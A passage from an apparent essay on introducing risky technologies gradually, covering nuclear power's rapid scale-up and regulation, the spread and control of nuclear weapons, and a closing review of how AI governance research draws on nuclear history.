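A design's service record can also stop being good evidence of safety if the factory no longer builds the aircraft as designed. On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside the hole were empty. The NTSB found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back or recorded the job. Downer finds this more ominous than a subtle design fault, because securing bolts is among the easiest parts of making an aircraft reliable. He takes it as a sign that Boeing's engineering culture has decayed, though he warns against drawing large conclusions from small samples. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, this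 time without waiting for a second accident.

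## Nuclear power stations: rapid scale-up and slow learning

A country can regulate each nuclear reactor carefully without introducing reactors gradually. Governments license every commercial reactor before it runs, inspectors work on site, and few accidents have harmed the public, so nuclear power seems, like aviation, to be a success of careful regulation. But in the 1960s, American electricity companies ordered dozens of reactors several times larger than any they had operated.

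A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms in the core of a reactor and uses the heat to make steam, which turns a generator. Most reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. The core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and give off energy as they decay. This decay heat starts at about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full output and takes days to die down. If water stops reaching the core during that time, the core can melt and release radioactive material.

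### From 60 megawatts to 1,000

Nuclear power stations in the United States grew gradually at first. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, the country's first commercial station opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Its modified naval reactor produced 60 megawatts (MW) of electricity, enough for a city of 100,000 people. Stations of 160 to 180 MW followed in Massachusetts, Illinois and New York. They ran dependably, but small reactors could not compete with coal on cost, and orders dried up.

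Manufacturers expected larger reactors to be cheaper per megawatt. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 515 MW station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that the company expected to lose money on the contract but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped making them.

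They did create a market. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) counts 52 reactor orders in 1966 and 1967. At the end of 1967, the United States had nine working reactors with a combined capacity of 1,004 MW, and utilities had ordered single reactors larger than that, at nearly 1,100 MW.

| Year | Largest commercial reactor running in the United States | Reactors that utilities were ordering |
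|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 MW | 160 to 180 MW |
| 1963 | About 200 MW | 515 MW (Oyster Creek) |
| 1967 | 436 MW, at full power only from December | 800 to 1,100 MW |
| 1973 | About 1,000 MW, at first held below full power | 1,000 MW and more |

By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors. Engineers had also been enlarging coal-fired stations since the early 1950s without waiting to see how the previous size performed. By the late 1960s this was causing trouble with coal too, but a reactor breakdown, unlike one at a coal station, could contaminate the surrounding area with radioactive material. *Nuclear Reactions*, a Resources article of the time, described the rush of reactor orders as remarkable because it rested on "calculated expectation" rather than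 demonstrated performance.

On paper, the AEC licensed stations in stages, with one licence to build a station and another to run it. The AEC would grant the first while safety questions were still open, expecting research to answer them during construction. But by the time it decided on the second, the utility had spent most of the money, and refusal had become very expensive. The AEC was also short of staff. Between 1965 and 1970, its regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%.

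### Twelve years to test the emergency cooling

Making reactors larger created a new safety problem. A reactor that produces 1,000 MW of electricity produces about 3,000 MW of heat, so its decay heat starts at around 200 MW after shutdown. A large core also sheds heat less easily because it has less surface for its volume. With the small early reactors, experts were confident that the containment building, the strong shell around the reactor, would hold the radioactive material even if the core melted.

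Manufacturers did not enlarge the containment in proportion to the reactor. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts advising the AEC, began to worry that a molten core could burn through the floor. At the committee's urging, the AEC set up a task force in 1966, which concluded the next year that containment might fail. Public safety now depended on preventing a meltdown by flooding the core with emergency water if a cooling pipe broke.

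Nobody had shown that emergency cooling would work in a large reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) planned a test reactor in Idaho, but the project ran late and the agency diverted some of the project's money to a more advanced type of reactor. In 1969, according to Invention & Technology, only three people at the AEC were evaluating emergency cooling designs for the new reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tried a rough simulation with an electrically heated core nine inches long (a real one is twelve feet). Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of the water escaped through the break that had caused the leak.

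The model differed from a power reactor in so many ways that the test did not prove the real system would fail. The AEC's response damaged the agency more than the result did. Walker and Wellock recount that officials tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency, and issued interim rules before their own experts had finished studying the problem. Emergency cooling did not get a proper test until 1978, when it performed better than expected in the Idaho test reactor. By then the United States had about 60 working reactors, up from 10 at the end of 1966.

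The engineers' confidence turned out to be justified, and in the meantime the interim rules provided a fairly cheap precaution by making some utilities run their reactors at lower power. But the evidence came too late to inform the decision to build. If the tests had gone badly, utilities would have had to modify or retire most of a national fleet instead of two or three stations.

### Whether a slower path was possible

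Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, in *The demise of nuclear energy* (1989), blame the way Americans made decisions about nuclear power. They argue that nobody debated the strategy thoroughly, and that the public would not have lost confidence if early safety decisions had been different. They say the physics of fission allowed many approaches, and they trace the trouble to enlarging one design and building it widely before anyone had learned enough from it.

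The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* draws on their history to explain how the light-water reactor won. Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, chose it because he needed a compact reactor that could be made to work quickly in a submarine. The Shippingport power station adapted the naval design because it was the only proven one. The fixed-price contracts of the 1960s then led to many more light-water reactors before engineers had properly explored alternatives, such as reactors cooled by gas or liquid sodium. Light-water reactors have been very safe in submarines, where the cores are much smaller than in power stations.

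The main difficulty with this argument is that small reactors had no buyers. Utilities had stopped ordering them because coal was cheaper, so without government funding, a slower scale-up might have meant no industry at all. Congress considered such a government programme in 1956, but narrowly rejected the bill, which would have required the AEC to build six pilot stations, each with a different design. The programme would have let engineers compare designs, although its sponsors wanted to use it to move faster than Britain and the Soviet Union.

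France also complicates the thesis, because it too built large light-water reactors quickly, and Pope reports in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* that nuclear power came to supply more than 70% of its electricity. But a single agency designed the French reactors to one basic pattern and a single utility ran them, so a lesson from one station usually applied to the others. The American combination of rapid growth and many reactor designs was probably worse than rapid growth alone.

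Scaling up quickly while learning slowly raised American utilities' construction costs. Regulators discovered problems while stations were half-built and ordered changes, and one firm counted 145 new regulations in the 1970s. Between 1967 and 1974 the time needed to build a reactor rose from 5.5 years to 8.5, while a coal station still took about five. New reactors cost utilities around $150 per kilowatt of capacity in about 1970 and $560 by 1976. The early figure is too low because the manufacturers were absorbing losses, but Montgomery and Quirk find that costs rose much faster than inflation even when that figure is excluded. They attribute the increases before 1970 mainly to bottlenecks among suppliers and at the AEC, and the later ones mainly to changes that opponents won in the licensing process, including stricter safety standards and environmental reviews.

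Regulators granted 23 construction permits in 1974 and only two in 1979. The industry had therefore stalled before its first famous accident.

### Why reactors are harder to know than jets

Downer argues that nuclear regulators cannot rely on service experience as aviation regulators do. The world had only about 400 commercial reactors in 2011, and they vary much more than jets. They come in several basic types, each with several generations, and builders adapt each station to local hazards such as earthquakes and floods. Because reactor designs are less stable than jet designs, regulators may learn little about one station from an accident at another. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts in other countries stressed how different their own reactors were. If they were right, they had also learned less from those accidents than an airline learns from a crash.

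Regulators therefore have to depend on tests and calculations, which are only as reliable as their assumptions. The safety assessments for Fukushima, on Japan's Pacific coast, underestimated the tsunami risk and assumed the backup generators would fail independently, but a single tsunami flooded most of them in March 2011.

The record of core melts shows how little the world's experience can settle. Pope counts 420 working reactors worldwide in 1989 and 443 in 2019. Those thirty years amount to about 13,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor in service for a year), and the years before and since bring the total to roughly 20,000. In that time five cores have melted in major accidents at commercial stations: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima. The rate is

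5/20,000 = 1/4,000 per reactor-year.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in 1975, uses a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. Cores in the world's reactors have melted at two and a half times that rate. At the benchmark rate, we would expect two melted cores by now instead of five, and the chance of five or more would be only about 5%.

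But that 5% is right only if cores fail independently, and the three Fukushima cores melted for the same reason. If we count accidents instead of cores, there have been three, or one per 6,700 reactor-years. Even if reactors met the benchmark, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. So after seventy years, we still can't tell from the record whether the world's reactors meet the benchmark.

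Other ways of counting are also reasonable, and with so few events, the choice changes the answer noticeably. Someone interested in American reactors might leave out Chernobyl, because its reactor was a Soviet type that Western regulators never licensed. Someone interested in all melted fuel might add Fermi 1, an experimental type of power station near Detroit where two of 103 fuel assemblies melted in the 1960s.

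Downer writes that even a perfect record up to 2011 would have been too short, by a factor of ten, to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. This is right for the stricter target that designers of new reactors commonly adopt, one melt per 100,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take 300,000 reactor-years without a melt. Demonstrating the benchmark of one in 10,000 would take 30,000, which is not so far from the world's total. But that total combines very different reactors, and fifty reactors of a single design would need 600 years to accumulate 30,000 reactor-years.

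His argument is weaker for smaller failures. Pumps, valves and instruments fail often enough to study, and many stations use similar ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, counted ten "near misses" at American stations in 2015. People can learn from such events without waiting for a meltdown, if somebody collects the reports and makes sure other operators act on them.

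### Three Mile Island and the operators' institute

Before 1979 nobody reliably passed on the lessons of incidents from one nuclear station to others. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed their mistake after about twenty minutes. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but the warning did not reach the operators of similar reactors.

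On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators shut down emergency pumps because they believed the core was full of water, and much of the core melted. Nobody was injured. A commission led by John Kemeny found that the NRC had sometimes favoured the industry's convenience over safety.

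The NRC responded with stricter training requirements, two resident inspectors at every station and a new office to collect operating data. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Operators complained that the agency's stream of detailed orders distracted them from running their reactors safely.

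The utilities also set up their own body in 1979, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years it sends a team to each station, including experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team spends a week or two watching control-room shifts and maintenance work, questioning staff, and comparing what it sees with the best practice elsewhere. It then grades the station and reports to the company's chief executive. INPO also circulates accounts of equipment failures and mistakes, so that operators in Pennsylvania learn about a stuck valve at a station in Ohio.

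Companies accept this scrutiny partly because an accident at one station hurts all of them. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences to all companies until February 1980. Chief executives also learn one another's grades at private meetings, which embarrasses those with the lowest grades, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which probably makes staff more candid with inspectors but prevents the public from checking its work.

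Around 1980, a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year. By the late 1990s, this happened less than once a year. Over the same period, the average reactor went from producing under 60% of its potential output to nearly 90%. Nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the NRC was tightening its rules at the same time and utilities had a strong financial reason to keep reactors running.

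Peer inspectors also missed at least one serious danger. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Still, INPO gave the industry a way to share experience across reactors of different designs, because many of the lessons concerned how people work. The government now relies on INPO enough that the NRC worked with it to prepare the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

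### The cost of going slowly

Defenders of nuclear power reply that the attention to reactor accidents ignores the harm from the fuels people burn instead. By widely used estimates, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution, and nuclear power causes about 0.03. A 1,000 MW station produces a terawatt-hour in roughly six or seven weeks.

The nuclear figure depends heavily on how many people Chernobyl killed, and The New Atlantis collects estimates that differ by a factor of 5,000. A supporter of nuclear power counts at most 200. A group of UN and other agencies estimated 4,000 by considering only the most contaminated areas. The physicist Lisbeth Gronlund calculated at least 27,000 by including small doses across the northern hemisphere, and a 2007 Russian publication claimed 985,000.

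Nuclear power has caused fewer deaths per terawatt-hour than coal under all of these estimates. The world's reactors have produced very roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so Gronlund's figure adds about 0.3 deaths per terawatt-hour, a small fraction of coal's 25. Even the Russian figure, which rests on assumptions that few experts accept, adds about 10.

Delay therefore leads to more deaths. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first of two reactors received its operating licence in 1976, six years after its construction permit. The second received its licence in 1987, thirteen years after its permit. A 1,000 MW reactor running 60% of the time, as was common then, produces about 5.3 terawatt-hours a year. If coal had to supply that electricity instead, it would cause about 130 extra deaths a year, or around 900 over a seven-year delay.

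That is an upper estimate, because coal did not necessarily fill the gap. Growth in electricity demand fell from over 7% a year to about 4% in the 1970s, and utilities postponed some reactors because they no longer needed them. Deaths per terawatt-hour also leave out other harms. By 2018 radiation from Fukushima had killed perhaps one worker, but containing the damage has cost Japanese taxpayers $188 billion. Even so, the defenders are right that introducing a technology slowly is safer only if the alternative is not already killing more people.

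It is less clear that regulation is the main reason for slow construction. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that regulation drove up costs, but Steve Thomas, writing for the Cato Institute in 2025, describes similar overruns under different regulators. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, six or seven years late and at more than twice the forecast cost. A similar project in South Carolina was abandoned in 2017, after customers had been paying for it for years. In Britain, the head of EDF Energy promised that Hinkley Point C would be generating power by Christmas 2017. The company now says that the plant may not be complete until 2032, and its estimated cost has risen from £18 billion to £35 billion in 2015 prices.

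Collingridge would have recommended smaller reactors. Several companies are now developing them, but they still face the pressure that made reactors larger in the 1960s. The American firm NuScale increased the output of its design in steps from 35 MW to 77 MW, and its rival Holtec roughly doubled the output of its own. Thomas thinks the reason is the same as in the 1960s, that a large reactor costs less per megawatt than several small ones. NuScale's first project, for a Utah-based group of municipal utilities, ended in 2023 because of rising costs.

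### Faster licensing in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to review all its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. According to Nuclear News' *The transformation of the NRC*, the agency changed more in 2025 than in any comparable period in the previous four decades. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that more than 25 sets of new rules were in progress by July 2026, including a 553-page licensing overhaul.

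A rule the NRC finalised in October 2026 lets companies support a commercial application with results from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the military. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. This could bring licensing closer to staged deployment. In the 1960s, by contrast, utilities ordered large reactors without any demonstration at that size. The rule's value will depend on how long the demonstration reactors run. The administration wanted several to start a chain reaction by 4 July 2026, but starting a reactor shows very little about how its materials will age.

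A second rule sets deadlines for the hearings in which opponents can contest a licence. These hearings often took years. The new targets are about a year for most cases and six months for the simplest, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026). Hearings will now run alongside the NRC's technical review instead of after it, and the safety standards do not change.

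There is some evidence that long reviews were useful. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a statistical study of American reactors, finds that those whose operating licences spent 10% longer under review later had about 4% fewer reportable safety events, even after controlling for many other differences between reactors. This doesn't prove that the extra time caused the difference, and most reportable events are minor.

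Longstreth and colleagues, who want more reactors and support several of the reforms, warn that sweeping changes could slow the NRC down while everyone learns the new procedures, and could make nuclear power lose the public trust it has regained. The AEC's history gives them some reason to worry. In 1956 the agency approved construction of Fermi 1 although its own advisory committee had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely.

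In November 2026 the NRC narrowed that committee's work. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on safety-significant matters, such as reactor technologies that are "truly novel or noteworthy". Longstreth and colleagues had recommended a similar change to spare the experts routine work. But the 737 MAX showed how hard it can be to tell a novel design from a modest change, and the reactors that alarmed the committee in 1966 were larger versions of a familiar type. The new rule also lets the committee take up emerging safety issues, which might have covered the 1966 case, but only if someone had first recognised that making a reactor larger was a safety issue.

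## Nuclear weapons: rapid development, slow spread

The United States developed and used nuclear weapons rapidly. Chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms in December 1938, and the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima less than seven years later, on 6 August 1945. American scientists had carried out one full test three weeks earlier, but it was of the plutonium design later used on Nagasaki, so the uranium design had never been fully tested before Hiroshima.

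The arsenals grew just as quickly. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959 (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

Only the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries was slow. In 1963 the US Defense Department predicted that eight more countries would get them, for a total of twelve. Knox and Squassoni (2021) point out that there are nine today. This history may show that people can keep some control of a technology they introduced in a rush, as long as few governments have it. It can't show that gradual introduction keeps a technology under control, because nuclear weapons were introduced quickly.

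### The attempt at international control

American officials first hoped to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons altogether. In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public electricity agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted its plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

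The consultants thought inspections alone would fail, because an inspector who found a uranium plant would have to work out what its owner meant to do with it. They proposed instead that a United Nations agency own all the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which people wrongly believed would be useless for weapons. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain a great advantage if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end.

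President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and changed the plan. His version, the Baruch Plan, left mining and refining to private companies. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The plan also began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept making bombs.

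The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months, the veto would remain, and each country would punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe call this failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. One cause was that whichever country acted first would be exposed if the other then quit. If the Soviet Union revealed its mines and laboratories first, the United States could quit with that information and all its bombs. The Soviet Union could likewise quit with its large army and secret bomb project intact if the United States destroyed its bombs first. A drug company that stops a trial halfway loses time and money,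 but a country that stopped halfway through disarmament might have been left defenseless against its rival.

Inspection raised a similar problem. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb.

Neither government wanted an agreement enough to take such risks. American forces in Europe were shrinking, and officials counted on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion. They also expected to keep their monopoly on it for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin had been committed to building one and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain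 Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

The Americans also negotiated badly. Baruch made the Security Council veto his main issue, although it hardly mattered, because other countries could go to war with a country that broke the treaty whatever the Council decided. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They think saving it would have required a very different history, such as one in which Stalin died in 1945 or there were two evenly matched powers.

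Rivalry kept the United States and the Soviet Union from agreeing on international control of nuclear weapons in 1946. Collingridge's dilemma doesn't explain this failure, and Collingridge counted rivalry as a separate obstacle. Everyone already knew what the bomb could do, and control was as easy as it would ever be because only one country had any bombs.

### The materials that are hard to make

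Secrecy did little to slow the spread of nuclear weapons; the difficult part of making them was getting the fissile material. Six days after Hiroshima, the US government published a semi-technical account of how it had made the bomb, and the Soviet secret police translated it and printed 30,000 copies.

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction, and weapons designers usually want about 90%. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically the same and only about 1% heavier, so separating the two takes a large plant, today usually with thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. Since natural uranium is about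 0.7% uranium-235, a country would need at least

25 kg / 0.007 ≈ 3,600 kg

of natural uranium, and more in practice because no plant extracts all of it. Plutonium requires a reactor to make it and a chemical plant to separate it from intensely radioactive used fuel.

These materials are a chokepoint, meaning a scarce, hard-to-hide input that governments can control to restrict a technology. A chokepoint delays a determined great power but does not stop it. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and could not exploit poor ore quickly, but it had a bomb within four years. The materials have been a much greater obstacle for smaller countries.

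Inspectors' work is difficult because nuclear power needs some of the same plants as nuclear weapons. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, and reaching that level takes well over half the work of reaching the 90% used in bombs. A country with a civilian enrichment plant has therefore already done much of what a bomb requires.

### How inspectors account for material

IAEA inspectors check nuclear material much as auditors check a warehouse. The operator of a plant records what comes in and what goes out. At intervals the operator takes stock, and inspectors count containers, weigh some of them and take samples for analysis. They then calculate

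material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The result should be close to zero but is never exactly zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to the inside of pipes.

In a large plant, measurement errors can exceed the amount of material needed for a bomb. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times what the IAEA counts as enough for a weapon, so someone could take enough for several bombs without producing a clear discrepancy. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras in storage rooms, and visit often. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth within one month.

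In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, 191 states had inspection agreements in force, and 144 had accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. The agency introduced the protocol in the 1990s, after discovering that Iraq had pursued a bomb in secret while inspectors were checking the material it declared.

All this, including detecting a loss within a month, depends on the government letting inspectors in. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in February 2026 Iran wrote that normal inspections had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). More attacks followed. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group in Washington, the IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran after 28 February, and its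 June report gave little detail about where the enriched uranium was.

### Why most countries accepted the restrictions

Countries agreed to inspections as part of a bargain. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five states that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to work towards disarmament. The other countries that joined promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections, and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

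Many countries also had less need of a bomb because an ally with nuclear weapons had promised to defend them. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) classifies each potential nuclear state by the threats it faced, its strength relative to its enemies and the protection it had from allies. An ally that offers protection can also threaten to withdraw it. South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay, and gave it up after the United States threatened to reconsider the whole alliance.

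Civilian nuclear power may even have helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Building reactors teaches a country skills useful for a bomb, but *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that it also attracts attention, which makes outsiders more likely to discover a secret weapons programme. A country that depends on foreign fuel and equipment also has more to lose from sanctions.

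According to Knox and Squassoni, most observers mainly credit the treaty with halting the spread. The dates are consistent with this, since six countries acquired the bomb in the 22 years from 1945 to 1967, about one every four years, and four have done so in the 58 years since the treaty, about one every fifteen. But the countries with the strongest motives and the best laboratories probably acquired the bomb first, so the spread might have slowed anyway. The treaty, the alliances and the inspections also developed over the same period, which makes it very hard to say how much each contributed.

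Experts' forecasts of how nuclear weapons would spread were poor throughout. According to an article on the history site Bunk, the CIA predicted after India's 1974 test that ten more countries had the potential and the incentives to build a bomb, but only three did. *Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) criticises the belief behind such predictions, that the number of nuclear states rises by a kind of historical law. A more charitable explanation is that governments, alarmed by the forecasts, adopted policies that slowed the spread. In that case, nuclear weapons could spread faster if governments abandoned those policies.

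### Programmes that states gave up

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one (a second summary of the same paper gives sixteen), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. About two-thirds of the countries that considered a bomb never got one. Some did not give up voluntarily. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and Iraq's programme ended only after the country lost a war in 1991.

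South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six in secret, starting in the late 1970s, and decided to dismantle them in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, so the threat that had justified the bombs was fading, and the government wanted to end the country's isolation. Some people suspect it also did not want to leave them to a Black-majority government. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors compared old production records with the remaining uranium to check that none was missing.

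South Africa could reverse its decision to build nuclear bombs fairly easily, even after ten years, because little depended on the weapons. It had only six, had never publicly admitted to having them, and had not promised to protect anyone else with them.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the nuclear weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine received security assurances in return, but Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. A government thinking of disarming today would have reason to doubt such assurances.

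### Today's arsenals

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the most widely used estimates of nuclear arsenals. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest retired. About 4,000 were deployed on missiles or at bomber bases, and more than 2,100 of those were ready to launch at short notice. The SIPRI (2026) figures by country are:

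| Country | First test | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
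| Israel | None acknowledged | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The total number of nuclear warheads is far below its peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, so the United States and Russia have undone much of their build-up. But the decline is ending. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the total now falls only because retired warheads are being dismantled, and that the number available for use rose by roughly 130 in a year.

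New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Its expiry left them without a shared limit for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. By December there were still no negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and President Trump had rejected a Russian offer to keep observing the old limits.

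On 19 November 2026, Trump met the Russian and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that morning that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons, but that deep cuts would be "a hard thing" for him to make. The American arsenal is more entrenched than South Africa's ever was, because dozens of allies rely on it and Russia and China have built their own partly in response to it.

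The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty is weakening as well. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. SIPRI also reports that several European governments, including Germany's, want French and British nuclear protection in addition to American protection.

### How much was luck

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and luck may be part of the reason. On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb was more than 200 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The break-up pulled out the pins that kept one bomb's arming system from starting. That bomb's parachute opened, its timers ran, and it generated a firing signal when it hit the ground. Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed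 the accident in 1969. He concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion, and that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have bypassed it.

The bomb had several safeguards, but one event defeated most of them at once. The same kind of common-cause failure stopped all four engines of the 747 in the volcanic ash. The Americans were slow to learn from such accidents. They kept armed bombers constantly in the air until 1968, and by then two more crashes had scattered plutonium in Spain and Greenland.

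One explosion in North Carolina would not have destroyed civilisation, but the near miss raises the question of how likely nuclear war has been. The peaceful record says little about this. By the rule of three, 81 years without a nuclear war put the yearly chance below about

3/81 ≈ 3.7%.

That limit is not very comforting, because a yearly chance of 3.7% would leave only a 5% chance of getting through the next 81 years. If the yearly chance were 1%, the chance of the peaceful record so far would be about 44%, and if it were 0.1%, about 92%. Since the record is quite likely under either of these last two assumptions, we can't use it to judge which is closer to the truth.

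The danger also varied from year to year. It was different in 1947, when only the United States had the bomb, than during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. And if a nuclear war had killed nearly everyone, hardly anyone would be left to make this calculation, so the people who make it will usually find no such war in their past, however great the danger was.

Zaidi and Dafoe face the same problem in studying the failure of international control, which happened only once and which a single large shock might have changed. They recommend studying individual decisions and how people made them instead of relying on the outcome. For nuclear war, that means studying near misses, just as Concorde's fifty burst tyres were more informative than its one crash. Nuclear near misses are harder to interpret, though. At Goldsboro, most of the safeguards failed and one worked, and people who agree on those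 facts can still disagree about how close the bomb came to exploding.

### The nuclear analogy in research on AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and sorts them by the problem they address:

- **Early governance of a transformative technology.** Toby Ord, for example, argues from Soviet spying on the American bomb project that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping a secret lead.
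- **International security and strategy.** Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the idea of mutual assured destruction, proposing that states deter one another from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Many of these works discuss an "IAEA for AI".
- **Domestic safety regulation.** Several authors take the American nuclear and aviation regulators as models, and some would make developers show in advance that certain risks are below a set level.

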